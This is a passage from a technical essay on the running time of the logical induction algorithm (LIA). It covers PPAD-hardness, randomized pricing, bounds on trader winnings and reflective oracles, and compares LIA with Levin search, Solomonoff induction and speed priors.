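
Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, showed that a fast enough algorithm for weak calibration would let randomized algorithms solve every PPAD problem in polynomial time. With d possible outcomes and a grid whose fineness is measured by ε, it would be enough for the algorithm to bring the calibration error down to ε^c in total time polynomial in d and 1/ε, for some constant c > 0 and every ε.

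The proof uses the forecaster to find a Nash equilibrium. In each round, the forecaster predicts the moves of two players. Each player then draws a move from a slightly blurred best reply to the forecast for the other player. If the forecasts are calibrated, they match these moves on average. So in a typical round the predicted strategies are close to best replies to each other, which makes them an approximate equilibrium.

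Hazan and Kakade's argument doesn't show that every logical inductor must be slow, because it depends on a guaranteed rate of calibration. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors become calibrated in the limit, but the logical induction criterion sets no rate. The argument would apply to a market that was guaranteed to become calibrated polynomially fast whatever the outcomes, including outcomes that react to its prices.

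PPAD-hardness doesn't settle how hard LIA's own price search is either. On day n, MarketMaker is given just one formula, which TradingFirm builds from a specific weighted list of traders. Some trader on the list encodes a difficult game, but others may trade the same sentences and move the prices away from that game's equilibrium.

Getting all the difficult games into the market is also a problem, because a trader's program receives only the number n and so can present only one order a day. If it went through all games in order of length, a game that takes s bits to describe would appear around day 2^s. By then, even a search that takes exponential time in s would take only polynomial time in n. The trader could instead write down one large game each day, but PPAD-hardness concerns methods that must work for every game, so it doesn't show that this sequence is hard. It does make it unlikely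 that any fast MarketMaker works for every combined trader.

### Drawing the prices at random

MarketMaker could avoid having to find fixed points by choosing its prices at random. Consider a trader that buys one share when the price is below 50 cents and sells one share otherwise. LIA doesn't allow this order because it doesn't vary continuously with the price, and at any single price the trader gains about 50 cents or more in some world. But if MarketMaker tosses a coin to choose between 49.9 and 50 cents, the trader buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one, so its average gain is a twentieth of a cent, whether the sentence is true or false.

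Such prices exist for any number of sentences. This can be shown with a game in which MarketMaker chooses a price list and an opponent chooses a world. If MarketMaker knew how likely the opponent was to make each sentence true, it could use those probabilities as prices. Every share would then cost what it was worth on average, so the trader's expected gain would be zero whatever it ordered. John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that MarketMaker can do just as well without knowing the probabilities if it chooses its prices at random in the right way. On a fine enough grid, this keeps the trader's expected gain close to zero in every world, even if the trader's orders aren't continuous.

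In *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, Foster and Hart (2021) divide forecasting methods along these lines. Fixed-point procedures give definite forecasts and involve solving problems in the class PPAD, while minimax procedures give random forecasts and require only linear programming. Linear programming finds the best solution to a set of linear inequalities, in time polynomial in the size of the program. For m sentences, a random choice among at most m + 3 price lists is enough.

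The linear program is still very large, with one variable for every price list on the grid, or 10^15 variables in the five-sentence example. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that avoids this. In a variational inequality, the problem is to find a point x in some region such that F(x)·(y − x) is at least −ε for every other point y in the region. If x is a price list and F(x) is minus the combined trader's order, this is MarketMaker's condition, with ε as the allowance. Finding such a point is PPAD-hard in general, even when F is linear and ε is fixed. The expected version requires only a random x that satisfies the inequality on average, and the paper's algorithm finds one in time polynomial in the number of dimensions and log(1/ε).

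The algorithm avoids searching the whole grid by using a routine that can answer any proposed probabilities with a price list that gives the trader no gain. For a market, the routine just posts those probabilities as the prices. At LIA's allowance of 2^(−n), log(1/ε) is proportional to n, so the number of steps no longer grows exponentially with n. The algorithm is slow in practice, and the paper also gives a simpler one whose running time is polynomial in 1/ε. That would be exponential in n at LIA's allowance, but polynomial with an allowance of 1/n². Neither method shortens the combined trader's formula, which Budgeter has already made exponentially long by listing worlds.

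For some orders, a single price list is also quick to find. *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* (2025) covers the case where there is a price list p* such that, whatever prices the trader faces, its order would at least break even if each share were worth its price in p*. The one-sentence example meets this condition with a price of 60 cents, and the matching-pennies example does with 50 cents for both sentences. No price list meets it for a trader that buys p − ½ shares, and so buys more as the price rises. LIA includes traders like this, so the condition isn't guaranteed to hold for it.

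### How far the fixed point can be relaxed

Other researchers have looked for weaker versions of a fixed point that are easier to find. One is an expected fixed point, a random list whose average stays the same when the adjustment rule is applied to every possible draw. Choosing at random from the eight lists in the matching-pennies loop gives an example, because the rule moves each list to the next. Anagnostides and colleagues note that a polynomial-time algorithm finds expected fixed points.

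An expected fixed point doesn't protect a market by itself. Suppose a trader buys 3 × (½ − p) shares, and the market sets the price p at 40 or 60 cents with equal probability. The rule moves 40 cents to 70 and 60 cents to 30, so the average stays at 50. But the trader buys 0.3 shares at the low price and sells 0.3 at the high one, for an average gain of 3 cents a day in every world. The market needs the condition from Zhang and colleagues, which counts the trader's gain and not just the average change in price.

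A convex expected fixed point must meet a stronger condition and is much harder to find. Anagnostides and colleagues show that it amounts to a fixed set, a finite set of points in which each point is an average of the rule's outputs on points in the set. The eight lists in the loop also form a fixed set. *On the Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (2026) had already linked certain equilibria to finding fixed points of contractions, which are rules that bring points closer together. Anagnostides and colleagues then proved that finding fixed sets is PPAD-hard when the allowed error shrinks polynomially with the number of dimensions and the set may have only polynomially many points.

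The argument is simplest for a loop of k points. A slowed-down version of the rule moves each point only a small fraction of the way to where the original rule would send it. A loop under the slower rule therefore lies in a small region, where the original rule moves all the points in nearly the same direction and by nearly the same distance. The moves around a loop add up to zero, so each must be close to zero, and every point in the loop is nearly a fixed point of the original rule. For general fixed sets, running several copies of the rule at different speeds guarantees that at least one copy reveals an approximate fixed point.

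### What random prices would cost

Random prices can be poor probabilities. In the matching-pennies example, the only fixed point prices both sentences at 50 cents, but MarketMaker could instead toss a coin and price both at either $1 or zero. The trader's expected gain would still be zero in every world, but the price of A would imply that A was certainly true or certainly false.

Publishing the average price instead doesn't always work. The trader that switches at 50 cents always buys at 49.95 cents, the average of 49.9 and 50, and gains about 50 cents if the sentence is true. Foster and Hart show that the random forecasts can all lie close together, but their general method again uses a fixed point.

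The guarantee against traders also becomes probabilistic. Suppose a world agrees with everything the deductive process will ever publish, and the random draws don't affect what is true in it. The combined trader can never be more than $2 behind in that world, and its expected gains total less than $1. By a standard inequality for games of chance, the probability that it ever gets $298 ahead is at most 1%. Its net worth in that world stays bounded with probability 1.

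The logical induction criterion requires more than this, because it covers all plausible worlds at once, including those that look best for the trader after the draws. A random market would need a new definition. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a variation where traders can't see the prices but can sample truth values with probabilities that match them, and the market only has to avoid exploitation with probability 1.

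A logical inductor with random prices would also lose some of its self-knowledge. The deductive process can eventually prove what LIA's price on day n was, because that price follows from LIA's program. If the price were random, the program alone wouldn't determine it, and the deductive process would have to receive each draw as an observation.

The most serious loss comes with sentences whose truth depends on their price. Suppose a sentence is true exactly when its price is below 50 cents, and the market again chooses between 49.9 and 50 cents. The trader that switches at 50 cents buys when the sentence is true and sells when it is false, so it gains about 50 cents every day. Foster and Hart call a forecast leaky if others can see it before they act. Random forecasts can lose their guarantee once others see the draw, while definite forecasts can stay smoothly calibrated when they leak.

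Finding random prices that work however the truth depends on the draw is as hard as the original problem. For each price list the market might draw, the truth could be whatever gives the trader the largest gain. If the trader's average gain is still within the allowance, its gain on at least one list must be too. That list would pass MarketMaker's test on its own, and checking the possible draws would find it. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is PPAD-hard even if the outcomes can depend on the draw only through quadratic functions. Their fast algorithm allows outcomes that depend on the draw linearly, but a sentence that switches from true to false at 50 cents doesn't depend on its price linearly.

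## Adding up the running time and finding where it goes

LIA's definition allows a builder to list the price of zero a trillion times before any other fraction, or to choose a deductive process that takes a century to compute each theorem, so Garrabrant and colleagues leave the running time "underspecified". To put an upper limit on it, we can assume that the builder pads the list of traders so that running them takes only slightly more than polynomial time. We can also assume that MarketMaker tries coarse binary fractions before fine ones, and that the deductive process quickly computes one short theorem a day.

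### Enormous orders from short formulas

A trader can order 10^30 shares by writing 31 digits, but it can also order a number of shares too long to write out in digits. The notation in the 2016 paper's appendix lets a trader name an intermediate result and reuse it, so a trader can start with 2 and square it repeatedly, using one line for each squaring. Ten squarings give 2^1,024, or about 10^308. A trader that writes n squarings on day n runs in polynomial time and orders 2^(2ⁿ) shares.

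LIA writes a separate copy of every trader for each whole-dollar budget up to C, a number larger than any trader's possible losses. Once the squaring trader joins, C is larger than 2^(2ⁿ), so LIA as written takes more than 2^(2ⁿ) steps on every later day. The order in which the traders are listed affects only when this begins. A trader that squares n² times a day raises this minimum to 2^(2^(n²)), and for every fixed k the list includes a trader that squares nᵏ times a day.

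LIA's running time is therefore at least doubly exponential. *e roi lemma*, an online explanation of one of the 2016 paper's proofs, also describes it in an aside as "at best, double-exponential time".

Using only budgets of $1, $2, $4 and so on would remove most of the copies, but the price search would still be slow. If a trader orders 2^(2ⁿ) × (0.7 − p) shares at price p, MarketMaker may have to compute the price to about 2ⁿ binary places. A grid that fine has about 2^(2ⁿ) prices for a single sentence.

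### Prices that get longer every day

LIA's prices can also become longer because Budgeter divides today's possible loss by the money a trader has left, which depends on what the trader paid before. If the trader has very little money left, a tiny change in today's prices can greatly change the order.

Suppose a trader with a $1 budget has a millionth of a dollar left in the worlds where its earlier bets lost. Today it orders one share each of B and not-B at any price. If the two prices sum to s dollars and s is more than 1, the pair loses s − 1 dollars in every plausible world. Budgeter allows the whole order when s is 1.000001 but only half of it when s is 1.000002.

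If we add a seller that has the same weight and always sells three quarters of a pair, the two orders cancel only when s is about $1.00000133. At exactly $1, the combined trader buys a quarter of a pair. MarketMaker ignores logic, so it counts a world where B and not-B are both true, and in that world the purchase gains 25 cents before weighting. That gain soon exceeds the day's allowance, so MarketMaker has to search until it finds prices with at least seven decimal places.

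The next day's prices may need twice as many decimal places. Trading formulas can multiply prices, so another trader with a $1 budget can choose today's order to leave itself exactly (s − 1)² dollars, or about 2 × 10^(−12) dollars, if its bet loses. If this trader orders a pair tomorrow against the same kind of seller, the prices will need about 12 decimal places. If a new trader of this kind arrives every day, they will need about 24 places the day after, and more than six million after 20 days.

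Changing Budgeter to remove any trader with $1 or less left would stop this growth, because Budgeter would then never divide by a number below 1. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses, so one of its copies has a budget at least $1 larger than it will ever need. That copy would keep trading, and the market would still meet the logical induction criterion.

### One day's work

The table gives upper estimates for day n. Here r is the total number of steps the traders on the list have taken so far, so they have written at most r characters and mentioned at most r sentences. The constant c may differ from one entry to the next.

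| Part of the work | LIA as written | LIA with three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Running the traders, including all earlier days | r | r |
| Checking worlds and writing the budgeted orders | 2^(2^(cr)) | 2^(cr) |
| Searching for prices | 2^(2^(cnr)) | 2^(cr²) |

The changes double the budgets, remove traders with $1 or less left, and make traders write their formulas out in full without naming intermediate results. A formula of r characters written out in full can't produce a number larger than about 2^(cr), and its value can't change faster than that as a price changes, so prices with about cr binary places are accurate enough. With at most r sentences to price, MarketMaker has at most 2^(cr²) lists of prices to try.

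For LIA as written, named results can make the numbers about 2^r times as long as the prices used to compute them. If this happens every day, the daily factors multiply over n days, which is why n appears in the bottom row.

Running the traders takes almost none of the time. If r is 1,000 and we ignore the constants, the changed LIA runs the traders in 1,000 steps, goes through about 10^301 worlds and tries up to 10^301,030 price lists. The price search takes the most time because each extra sentence doubles the number of worlds but multiplies the number of price lists by 2^1,000.

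Doubling the budgets and removing nearly bankrupt traders don't weaken what LIA achieves, but banning named results might, because it shrinks the class of traders. Garrabrant and colleagues use named results so that a trader can refer to its own earlier trades. Without them, a trader has to copy out the formulas for those trades wherever they occur, which can double the formulas' length every day.

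These estimates also show that LIA's running time is primitive recursive, meaning a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. MarketMaker's search meets this condition because the formula limits how finely it has to search. The result holds for any deductive process and list of traders whose own running times are primitive recursive.

### How much a defeated trader can win

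LIA prevents every efficient trader from winning unlimited money, but a trader can win a great deal before the prices change. Let G be the amount that trader k with a budget of b dollars has gained in some plausible world. This copy contributes G × 2^(−k−b) to the combined trader, and all the other copies together lose at most $2. The combined trader's net worth is therefore at least G × 2^(−k−b) − 2. MarketMaker keeps it below $1, so

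G < 3 × 2^(k+b).

For trader 20 with a budget of $3, the limit is 3 × 2^23, or about $25 million. If that trader buys a pair of A and not-A for 90 cents every day, it never loses money, so a budget of $1 is enough and the limit is about $6.3 million. LIA's guarantee still allows the prices to sum to 90 cents on almost 63 million days.

The limit grows quickly when a trader has to wait for a proof. Suppose the first trader on the list buys a share of "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and the deductive process publishes the sentence on day 30. The trader needs a budget of $15 and can win up to 3 × 2^16, or $196,608. Winning that much would take about 393,000 days. If the sentence appears on day 60 instead, the trader needs a budget of $30, and the limit rises to about $6.4 billion.

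Most of this comes from LIA's choice of weights. The builder could give trader k the weight 1/(k(k+1)) instead of 2^(−k), and use budgets of 2^j dollars with weights 4^(−j). The combined trader would still risk at most $2, and the limit would become 3 × k(k+1) × 4^j, which is $20,160 for trader 20 with a budget of $4. The pair buyer could win at most $1,260, which allows 12,600 days of mispricing instead of 63 million.

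Better weights help most with traders far down the list. A 100-bit program that comes after 2^100 others has a limit of more than 2^(2^100) dollars under LIA's weights. Under the new weights its limit is about 2^200 dollars multiplied by a factor for its budget.

### Why nobody can compute the number of days in advance

A limit on winnings also limits the number of costly mistakes, but those mistakes may come at any time. The pair buyer might see correct prices for a billion days and then see them sum to 90 cents again.

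For provable sentences, no computable function can give a day after which the mistakes are over. Garrabrant and colleagues show that such a function would let us decide whether any sentence is provable, by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a price lower than the function allows.

The price search has to succeed for every unprovable sentence, so the price of such a sentence has to stay away from $1. If a sentence φ is unprovable, not-φ remains true in some plausible worlds forever. Suppose the price of not-φ approached zero. A trader could buy one share at 50 cents or less, another at 25 cents or less, another at 12.5 cents or less, and so on. It would spend at most $1 in total, and in the worlds where not-φ is true it would own more and more shares worth $1 each. This would exploit the market, so in a logical inductor the price of not-φ can't approach zero and the price of φ can't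 approach $1.

The price may still settle very close to $1, so the argument needs a function that works for every threshold. If the price of an unprovable sentence settles at 99.5 cents, a search for only prices of 99 cents or lower may never succeed, but it will succeed if it also covers prices of 99.9 cents or lower.

Counting steps instead of days doesn't help. Each day takes at least one step, so a computable limit on the steps would also be a computable limit on the days.

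Plain proof search has the same limitation. No computable function can give a day by which the deductive process will publish each provable sentence. If one could, we could decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting until that day and checking whether it had appeared, but provability is undecidable. LIA's limit on winnings doesn't remove this limitation, because the trader that buys "1+1=2" needs a budget that covers its losses until publication, and nobody can compute in advance, for every sentence, how large that budget must be.

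Slow computation can also add to the wait by delaying when a trader can reuse its money. *e roi lemma* describes a trader that copies a series of profitable bets but risks no more than $1 at a time. Before it can use the same dollar again, it has to confirm that an earlier bet has paid off in every plausible world. Its program receives only the day number, so it simulates the deductive process and the whole market from the beginning. If simulating the first m days takes 2^(2^m) steps and the program can spend about n steps simulating on day n, it can't confirm a profit made on day 10 until about day 10^308. The trader still wins unlimited money if the opportunities never end, which is enough for the proof. Other traders may make the market correct its prices much sooner, but this proof doesn't guarantee that.

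### Handing the searches to an oracle

Another way to find where LIA's time goes is to imagine a device that does the difficult searches instantly, then count the remaining work. Bounded oracle induction is a version of logical induction that uses such a device, called a reflective oracle. The oracle takes a randomized program and a number p, and returns whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may call the oracle, even to query its own output. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may return a random answer, which prevents contradictions.

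Programs that consult the oracle about other programs could form an endless chain. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* describes a restricted version in which every program in the chain has to stay within a common time limit, so no program can gain extra computing time by passing work down the chain.

The oracle can solve satisfiability. To test a formula with v variables, we query the oracle about a program that picks truth values at random and outputs 1 if they make the formula true. The program outputs 1 with probability at least 2^(−v) if the formula is satisfiable and probability zero if it isn't, so asking whether the probability is greater than 2^(−v−1) tells us which is the case. The inductor uses a similar method to check whether a trader has overspent. It queries the oracle about a program that picks a day and a world at random and checks the trader's net worth there.

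The inductor gets its prices from the oracle's answers about the inductor itself. Each day it randomly picks a trader and a budget, with smaller budgets more likely. The trader outputs a condition, such as "A is true", and the inductor draws a world from its own probabilities given that condition. If the trader is over budget or too slow, the inductor draws from its own probabilities without any condition.

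Suppose the inductor picks a trader that names A with probability 1/4, a trader that names not-A with probability 1/8, and otherwise draws from its own probabilities. If p is the probability of A, then p = 1/4 + (5/8)p, so p = 2/3. The oracle's answers about the inductor have to be consistent with this fixed point.

Each trader in this system effectively spends $1 a day on shares in its condition. At a price of 2/3, the trader that names A gets $1.50 back if A is true and nothing otherwise. The trader that names not-A pays $1/3 a share and gets $3 back if A is false. Traders that name no condition get their dollar back. If A is true, the average return is 1/4 × $1.50 + 5/8 × $1 = $1. If A is false, it is 1/8 × $3 + 5/8 × $1 = $1. So the traders as a group break even either way, as they nearly do at LIA's prices.

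*oracle induction proofs* uses f(n) for the number of steps each trader may take on day n and l(n) for the number of basic sentences the inductor considers that day. To find a price, the inductor repeatedly queries the oracle about whether a probability is above or below the middle of a range. This takes l(n) + log₂ l(n) + 2n + 7 rounds, with the logarithm rounded up. With 100 sentences on day 10, that is 134 rounds, which give the price to 134 binary places. MarketMaker would have about 2^134 candidate prices for each sentence on a grid that fine.

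The programs that the oracle has to answer questions about, including the inductor itself, take at most a constant times

l(n)³ + n³ l(n)² + l(n) f(n) + f(n) log f(n)

steps. If f(n) is n⁵ and l(n) is n², this is about n⁷, so the inductor takes about n² times as long as a single trader is allowed. Polynomial-time traders therefore require only polynomial work outside the oracle, which leaves the exponential cost in the searches for worlds and prices.

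The oracle would be very hard to build. A polynomial-time version would solve satisfiability and so prove that P = NP. One could also query it with different values of p to count how many assignments make a formula true, which most computer scientists believe is harder than finding one.

Bounded oracle induction also uses one time limit f(n) for all traders, while a logical inductor has to defeat traders with every polynomial time limit. Traders in bounded oracle induction must evaluate their orders within the limit, whereas LIA's traders only have to write them down. Bounded oracle induction also doesn't let a trader lose more than $1 a day, which excludes the trader that orders 2^(2ⁿ) shares.

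It isn't known whether these restrictions preserve all the properties of logical inductors. Most of the traders in the 2016 paper's proofs fit the restrictions, but two proofs need new traders. One is the proof that prices are unbiased when the market learns the results of its forecasts soon enough, and the other is the proof that a market's conditional probabilities also resist exploitation. A conjecture holds that suitable traders exist for both. If it is true, oracle inductors have all the desirable properties that Garrabrant and colleagues proved for logical inductors.

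A separate conjecture is that neither kind of inductor can replace the other. Some ordinary polynomial-time trader would exploit an oracle inductor that no polynomial-time oracle trader can exploit, and some polynomial-time oracle trader would exploit a logical inductor. Oracle traders can randomize among many conditions, and the resulting trade may involve too many sentences for an ordinary trader to write down in polynomial time.

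## Comparing the cost with Levin search and Solomonoff induction

Levin search, like LIA, tries every program on a list, but it takes only a constant factor longer than the best one. Solomonoff induction combines all computable predictors, and no program can carry it out. Logical induction needs more computation than Levin search but less than Solomonoff induction, mainly because a market can't stop when one program succeeds.

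### Levin search

Some problems are hard to solve but easy to check. Finding the factors of 8,633 takes some work, but checking that they are 89 and 97 takes one multiplication. Leonid Levin stated in *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973) that, for problems of this kind, there is a single algorithm that is as fast as any other up to a constant factor.

Levin search writes programs as strings of bits, none of which is the beginning of another. It runs all of them in parallel and gives each l-bit program a 2^(−l) share of the total time. A 3-bit program gets one step in eight, and a 20-bit program gets one step in 1,048,576. Because no program begins another, the shares add up to at most 1. When a program prints an answer, Levin search uses that program's share to check it, and it returns the first answer that passes.

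Suppose an l-bit program finds a correct answer in t steps, and checking that answer takes c steps. Levin search returns this answer or an earlier one within 2^l × (t + c) total steps, because by then it has spent t + c steps running the program and checking its answer. Every program that solves the problem gives such a bound, so the running time is at most the smallest of them.

For a 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps including the check, the bound is 1,048,576 × 1,000, or about a billion steps. A computer that takes a billion steps a second would need about one second. With a 40-bit program it would need 13 days, and with a 100-bit program about 4 × 10^16 years. The factor, 1,048,576 for the 20-bit program, depends on the program's length but not on the input. If a harder input takes the 20-bit program 10^12 steps, Levin search takes about 10^18.

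*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) compares Levin search with an even simpler schedule. This schedule runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, in the order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4. The kth program takes about 2^k times as long as it would alone. A 20-bit program may come after a million others, so its factor could be 2^1,000,000. But Levin search is itself a program with a fixed place on the list, so the simple schedule runs it too and is slower than it by at most a constant factor.

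The survey *On Optimal Inverters* notes that Levin search never halts if no correct answer exists. It can find an assignment that satisfies a logical formula, but it can't report that there is none. If P = NP, Levin search already finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time whenever they exist, even though nobody has identified the fast program among those it runs.

### Replacing the check with a proof

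A slow check limits how fast Levin search can be. In Hutter's example of multiplying two large matrices, checking a proposed product takes as long as the fastest multiplication method considered, so Levin search can't be faster than that method. Hutter's own algorithm avoids the check. It starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and looks for a faster program together with a proof that the two always give the same output.

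The algorithm spends 10% of its time going through all proofs in a formal system. It keeps those which prove that some program computes the same function as the original and runs within a stated time limit. It spends another 10% computing these limits for the given input. It spends the remaining 80% running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until the program finishes.

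If a program provably solves the problem within t(x) steps on input x, Hutter's algorithm takes at most

5 × t(x) + d × (the time needed to compute t(x)) + c

steps. The constants d and c depend on the program but not on x. The factor of 5 replaces Levin's 2^l, but c is enormous because the algorithm may have to go through every shorter proof first. Hutter puts c at about 40 × 2^(m+1) × m² for a proof of m bits, apart from another constant. A proof of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, makes this about 10^309 steps. Ignoring the middle term, Hutter's algorithm would overtake Levin search with a 20-bit program only on inputs that took that program about 10^303 steps.

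Hutter's algorithm applies to LIA because LIA's program specifies exactly which prices to post on day n. Apart from the other two terms in its time bound, the algorithm would compute those prices in at most five times as long as any program that provably does so within a known time limit. But it would have to reproduce LIA's exact prices, and another logical inductor with different prices might need far less computation. The logical induction criterion doesn't specify a single correct list of prices for each day, so Hutter's algorithm can't search for the market that meets it with the least computation.

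### Mixing all computable predictors

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a method for predicting the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) begins with a simple version that averages the forecasts of all computable predictors. Each predictor i starts with a positive weight w(i), and the weights add up to at most 1. After each bit, the method multiplies every predictor's weight by the probability that predictor gave to the bit that occurred, then rescales the weights. If one predictor always gives 1 a probability of 90% and another always gives it 50%, ten 1s in a row multiply the ratio of the first predictor's weight to the second's by about 357.

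Let μᵢ(x) be the probability that predictor i gives to a whole sequence x, and ξ(x) the probability that the mixture gives it. Then

ξ(x) = w(1)μ₁(x) + w(2)μ₂(x) + … ≥ w(i)μᵢ(x).

The mixture therefore dominates each predictor i, which means that it gives every sequence at least w(i) times the probability that predictor i gives it. The dominance constant w(i) is the same for sequences of every length.

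This constant also limits the mixture's total error, measured by log loss. A forecast that gave probability p to the bit that occurred has a log loss of −log₂ p, which is zero for a forecast of 100% and one bit for 50%. Over any sequence, the mixture's total log loss exceeds predictor i's by at most −log₂ w(i). If a predictor with weight 2^(−20) forecasts every bit correctly with certainty, the mixture's total log loss is at most 20 bits, so it can give the correct bit a probability of 50% or less at most 20 times.

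A 20-bit description thus multiplies the running time of Levin search by about a million, but adds only 20 bits to the mixture's total loss. Solomonoff's method is hard to carry out because no program can list all and only the computable predictors. Such a program would have to determine which programs always produce a forecast. LIA solves a similar problem by putting a polynomial time limit on every trader, but for any computable list of time limits, some computable predictor needs more time than any limit on the list allows.

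### Putnam's diagonal argument

An argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that a better way of listing the predictors wouldn't help. In 1963 Putnam criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formal method for learning from evidence. Putnam wanted such a method to be computable and to eventually detect every computable pattern, but no method can do both.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. For any computable predictor, we can build a sequence one bit at a time, always choosing a bit to which the predictor gives a chance of 50% or less. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns it. Its log loss is at least one bit at every step, while another computable predictor, which simply runs the construction, has no loss.

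For example, Laplace's rule of succession sets the probability that the next bit is a 1 to (number of 1s so far + 1) / (number of bits so far + 2). The first forecast is 50%, and we can choose a 1. The next forecast is 67%, so we choose a 0. Then the forecast is 50% again and we choose another 1. Continuing this way gives 101010…, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never predicts.

Solomonoff's 1964 paper also proposed a different method, which Levin later made precise. Sterkenburg presents it as an attempt to avoid Putnam's argument by enlarging the class. The method assigns a string x the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, produces output beginning with x when fed random bits. Some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of the next 0 and the next 1 can add up to less than one. A computer can approximate the probability of x from below by running more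 programs for longer. This larger class does contain a member that dominates all the others.

But a forecast is the ratio of two such probabilities, which can fall as well as rise while both numbers increase. Schubert (1977), in *Predictability and Randomness*, proves that for methods of this kind the forecasts need not be approachable from below. Sterkenburg shows that the universal method's forecasts never are. Anyone who uses it must therefore decide when to stop computing and accept the current approximation. If a program makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and Putnam's argument applies to it.

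A similar conflict arises when we assign probabilities to mathematical sentences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that no formula of arithmetic can define probabilities that give every arithmetical truth probability 1. If only provable sentences must get probability 1, a formula can define the probabilities, but no program can compute them. Logical inductors avoid the conflict by meeting this requirement only in the limit. A program can compute the prices for any day, and the price of each provable sentence approaches $1. No program can compute the limiting prices, because such a program could separate the provable sentences from the refutable ones, which is impossible.

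### Penalising slow programs

Solomonoff induction becomes computable if slow programs count for less. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a speed prior of this kind in 2002, and *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) introduced another. In the 2016 version, an l-bit program that prints the data in t steps contributes 2^(−l)/t to the probability of the data. A 20-bit program that takes 1,000 steps contributes about one billionth, the reciprocal of the number of steps Levin search would take to run it. Schmidhuber's version penalises length twice, so an l-bit program contributes about 2^(−2l)/t.

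A penalty on running time makes the bound on total error grow slowly with the length of the data. Suppose a 20-bit program prints the first n bits in n³ steps. The speed prior of Filan and colleagues gives those bits a probability of at least 2^(−20)/n³, so its total log loss is at most 20 + 3 log₂ n. For the first million bits, this bound is about 80 bits, compared with 20 for Solomonoff induction. The number of errors under Schmidhuber's prior also grows at most logarithmically on sequences that a polynomial-time program generates. For random data whose probabilities can be estimated in polynomial time, Filan and colleagues prove a bound for their own prior but leave open whether one holds for Schmidhuber's.

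| | Schmidhuber's prior | Prior of Filan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time for any n bits | At most exponential in n | At most doubly exponential in n |
| Computing time on data from a polynomial-time program | Polynomial in n | At most exponential in a power of n |
| Polynomial time on all data? | No | No |

These times are for computing each prior to within a fixed percentage. Both methods run programs in phases, doubling the computation each time, until the programs not yet included can add only a small fraction to the total. With Schmidhuber's prior, the programs left after k phases add at most 2^(−k). The other prior reduces the weight of long programs less, and there are so many of them that the bound falls only to about 2/k. For 20 bits of data and ignoring smaller factors, about 40 phases are enough for Schmidhuber's prior, or roughly 10^14 steps. For the other prior,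 the bound guarantees the same accuracy only after about a million phases, which take more than 2^1,000,000 steps.

Schmidhuber's prior takes much less computation on easy data. Once a short, fast program reproduces the data, it contributes so much that the computation can stop early. If that program takes n³ steps, predicting the next bit takes at most about n⁷ log n steps. The running time depends on how easy the data is, much as the running time of Levin search depends on how easy the problem is.

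Neither prior runs in polynomial time on all data, and the proof is a version of Putnam's. If either did, a program could generate a sequence in polynomial time by always choosing the bit that the prior considered less likely. The prior would be wrong every time, which contradicts the logarithmic bound on its errors for sequences generated in polynomial time. Filan and colleagues note that the speed priors and Solomonoff's method all lie outside the class they can predict, because they can predict everything in it.

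A method can stay within polynomial time if it competes against fewer competitors. Filan and colleagues describe a method by Vladimir Vovk that fixes a polynomial time limit in advance. Vovk's method runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee covers only sources within the chosen limit.

### Why LIA has no constant factor

Levin search can stop because it can check whether a program has succeeded. LIA can't check which trader is right, because exploitation is defined over infinitely many days and no finite record can show whether a trader exploits the market. A trader that has made $1,000 in a hundred days may lose it all the next day, and one that has only lost money may profit every day from then on.

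A single outcome can't show whether a logical inductor's price was right. For example, 10 cents may be the best price for "this remote digit of π is a 7" even if the digit turns out to be a 7. Levin search could look for a proof that settles the digit, but it would return nothing until it found one, while a logical inductor has to post a price in the meantime.

Once a trader has joined, LIA must also include its order every day, so LIA has to run even the slowest trader. The running time of Levin search, by contrast, is limited by the fastest successful program. Suppose three programs can solve a checkable problem in 100, 1,000 and 100,000 steps. If the fastest is two bits long and the check takes ten steps, Levin search returns an answer within 440 steps, however long the other two take. If three traders take the same times to write their orders, LIA needs 101,100 steps just to run them.

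To be only a constant factor slower than every trader, a market would have to run within a constant factor of one that spends a few steps a day writing the same short order, while also countering traders that take n⁵⁰ steps on day n. There is also no slowest trader to compare the market with, because no single polynomial bounds the running times of all the efficient traders.

Even after every trader has finished running, LIA has to find prices for their combined order, because one trader's purchases can change what another wants to trade. If one trader buys A until its price reaches 70 cents, another may start selling pairs of A and not-A because together they now cost more than $1. Its sales push both prices down, and the first trader buys again. Programs in Levin search don't affect one another's answers. Solomonoff's predictors don't see the mixture's forecast before giving their own,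 so a weighted average is enough to combine their forecasts.

LIA has a factor that depends on a trader's place on the list, but this factor limits the trader's winnings, not LIA's running time.

Levin search could still replace the price search in LIA's MarketMaker. MarketMaker can check any proposed list of prices by evaluating the combined trader's formula, and an acceptable list always exists. Levin search would therefore find one within a constant factor of the time taken by the fastest program for the task, even if nobody knew in advance which shortcut worked for LIA's formulas. But the formula would be just as long, and the constant factor would apply only to the price search.

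| Method | Competes with | Guarantee | Overhead | Belongs to the class it competes with? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levin search | All programs that solve a given checkable problem | Finds a correct answer if a program does | At most 2^l times the program's time plus the check | Yes, whenever the problem has answers |
| Solomonoff induction | All computable predictors | Total log loss at most −log₂ w(i) above predictor i's | Infinite, since no program computes it | No |
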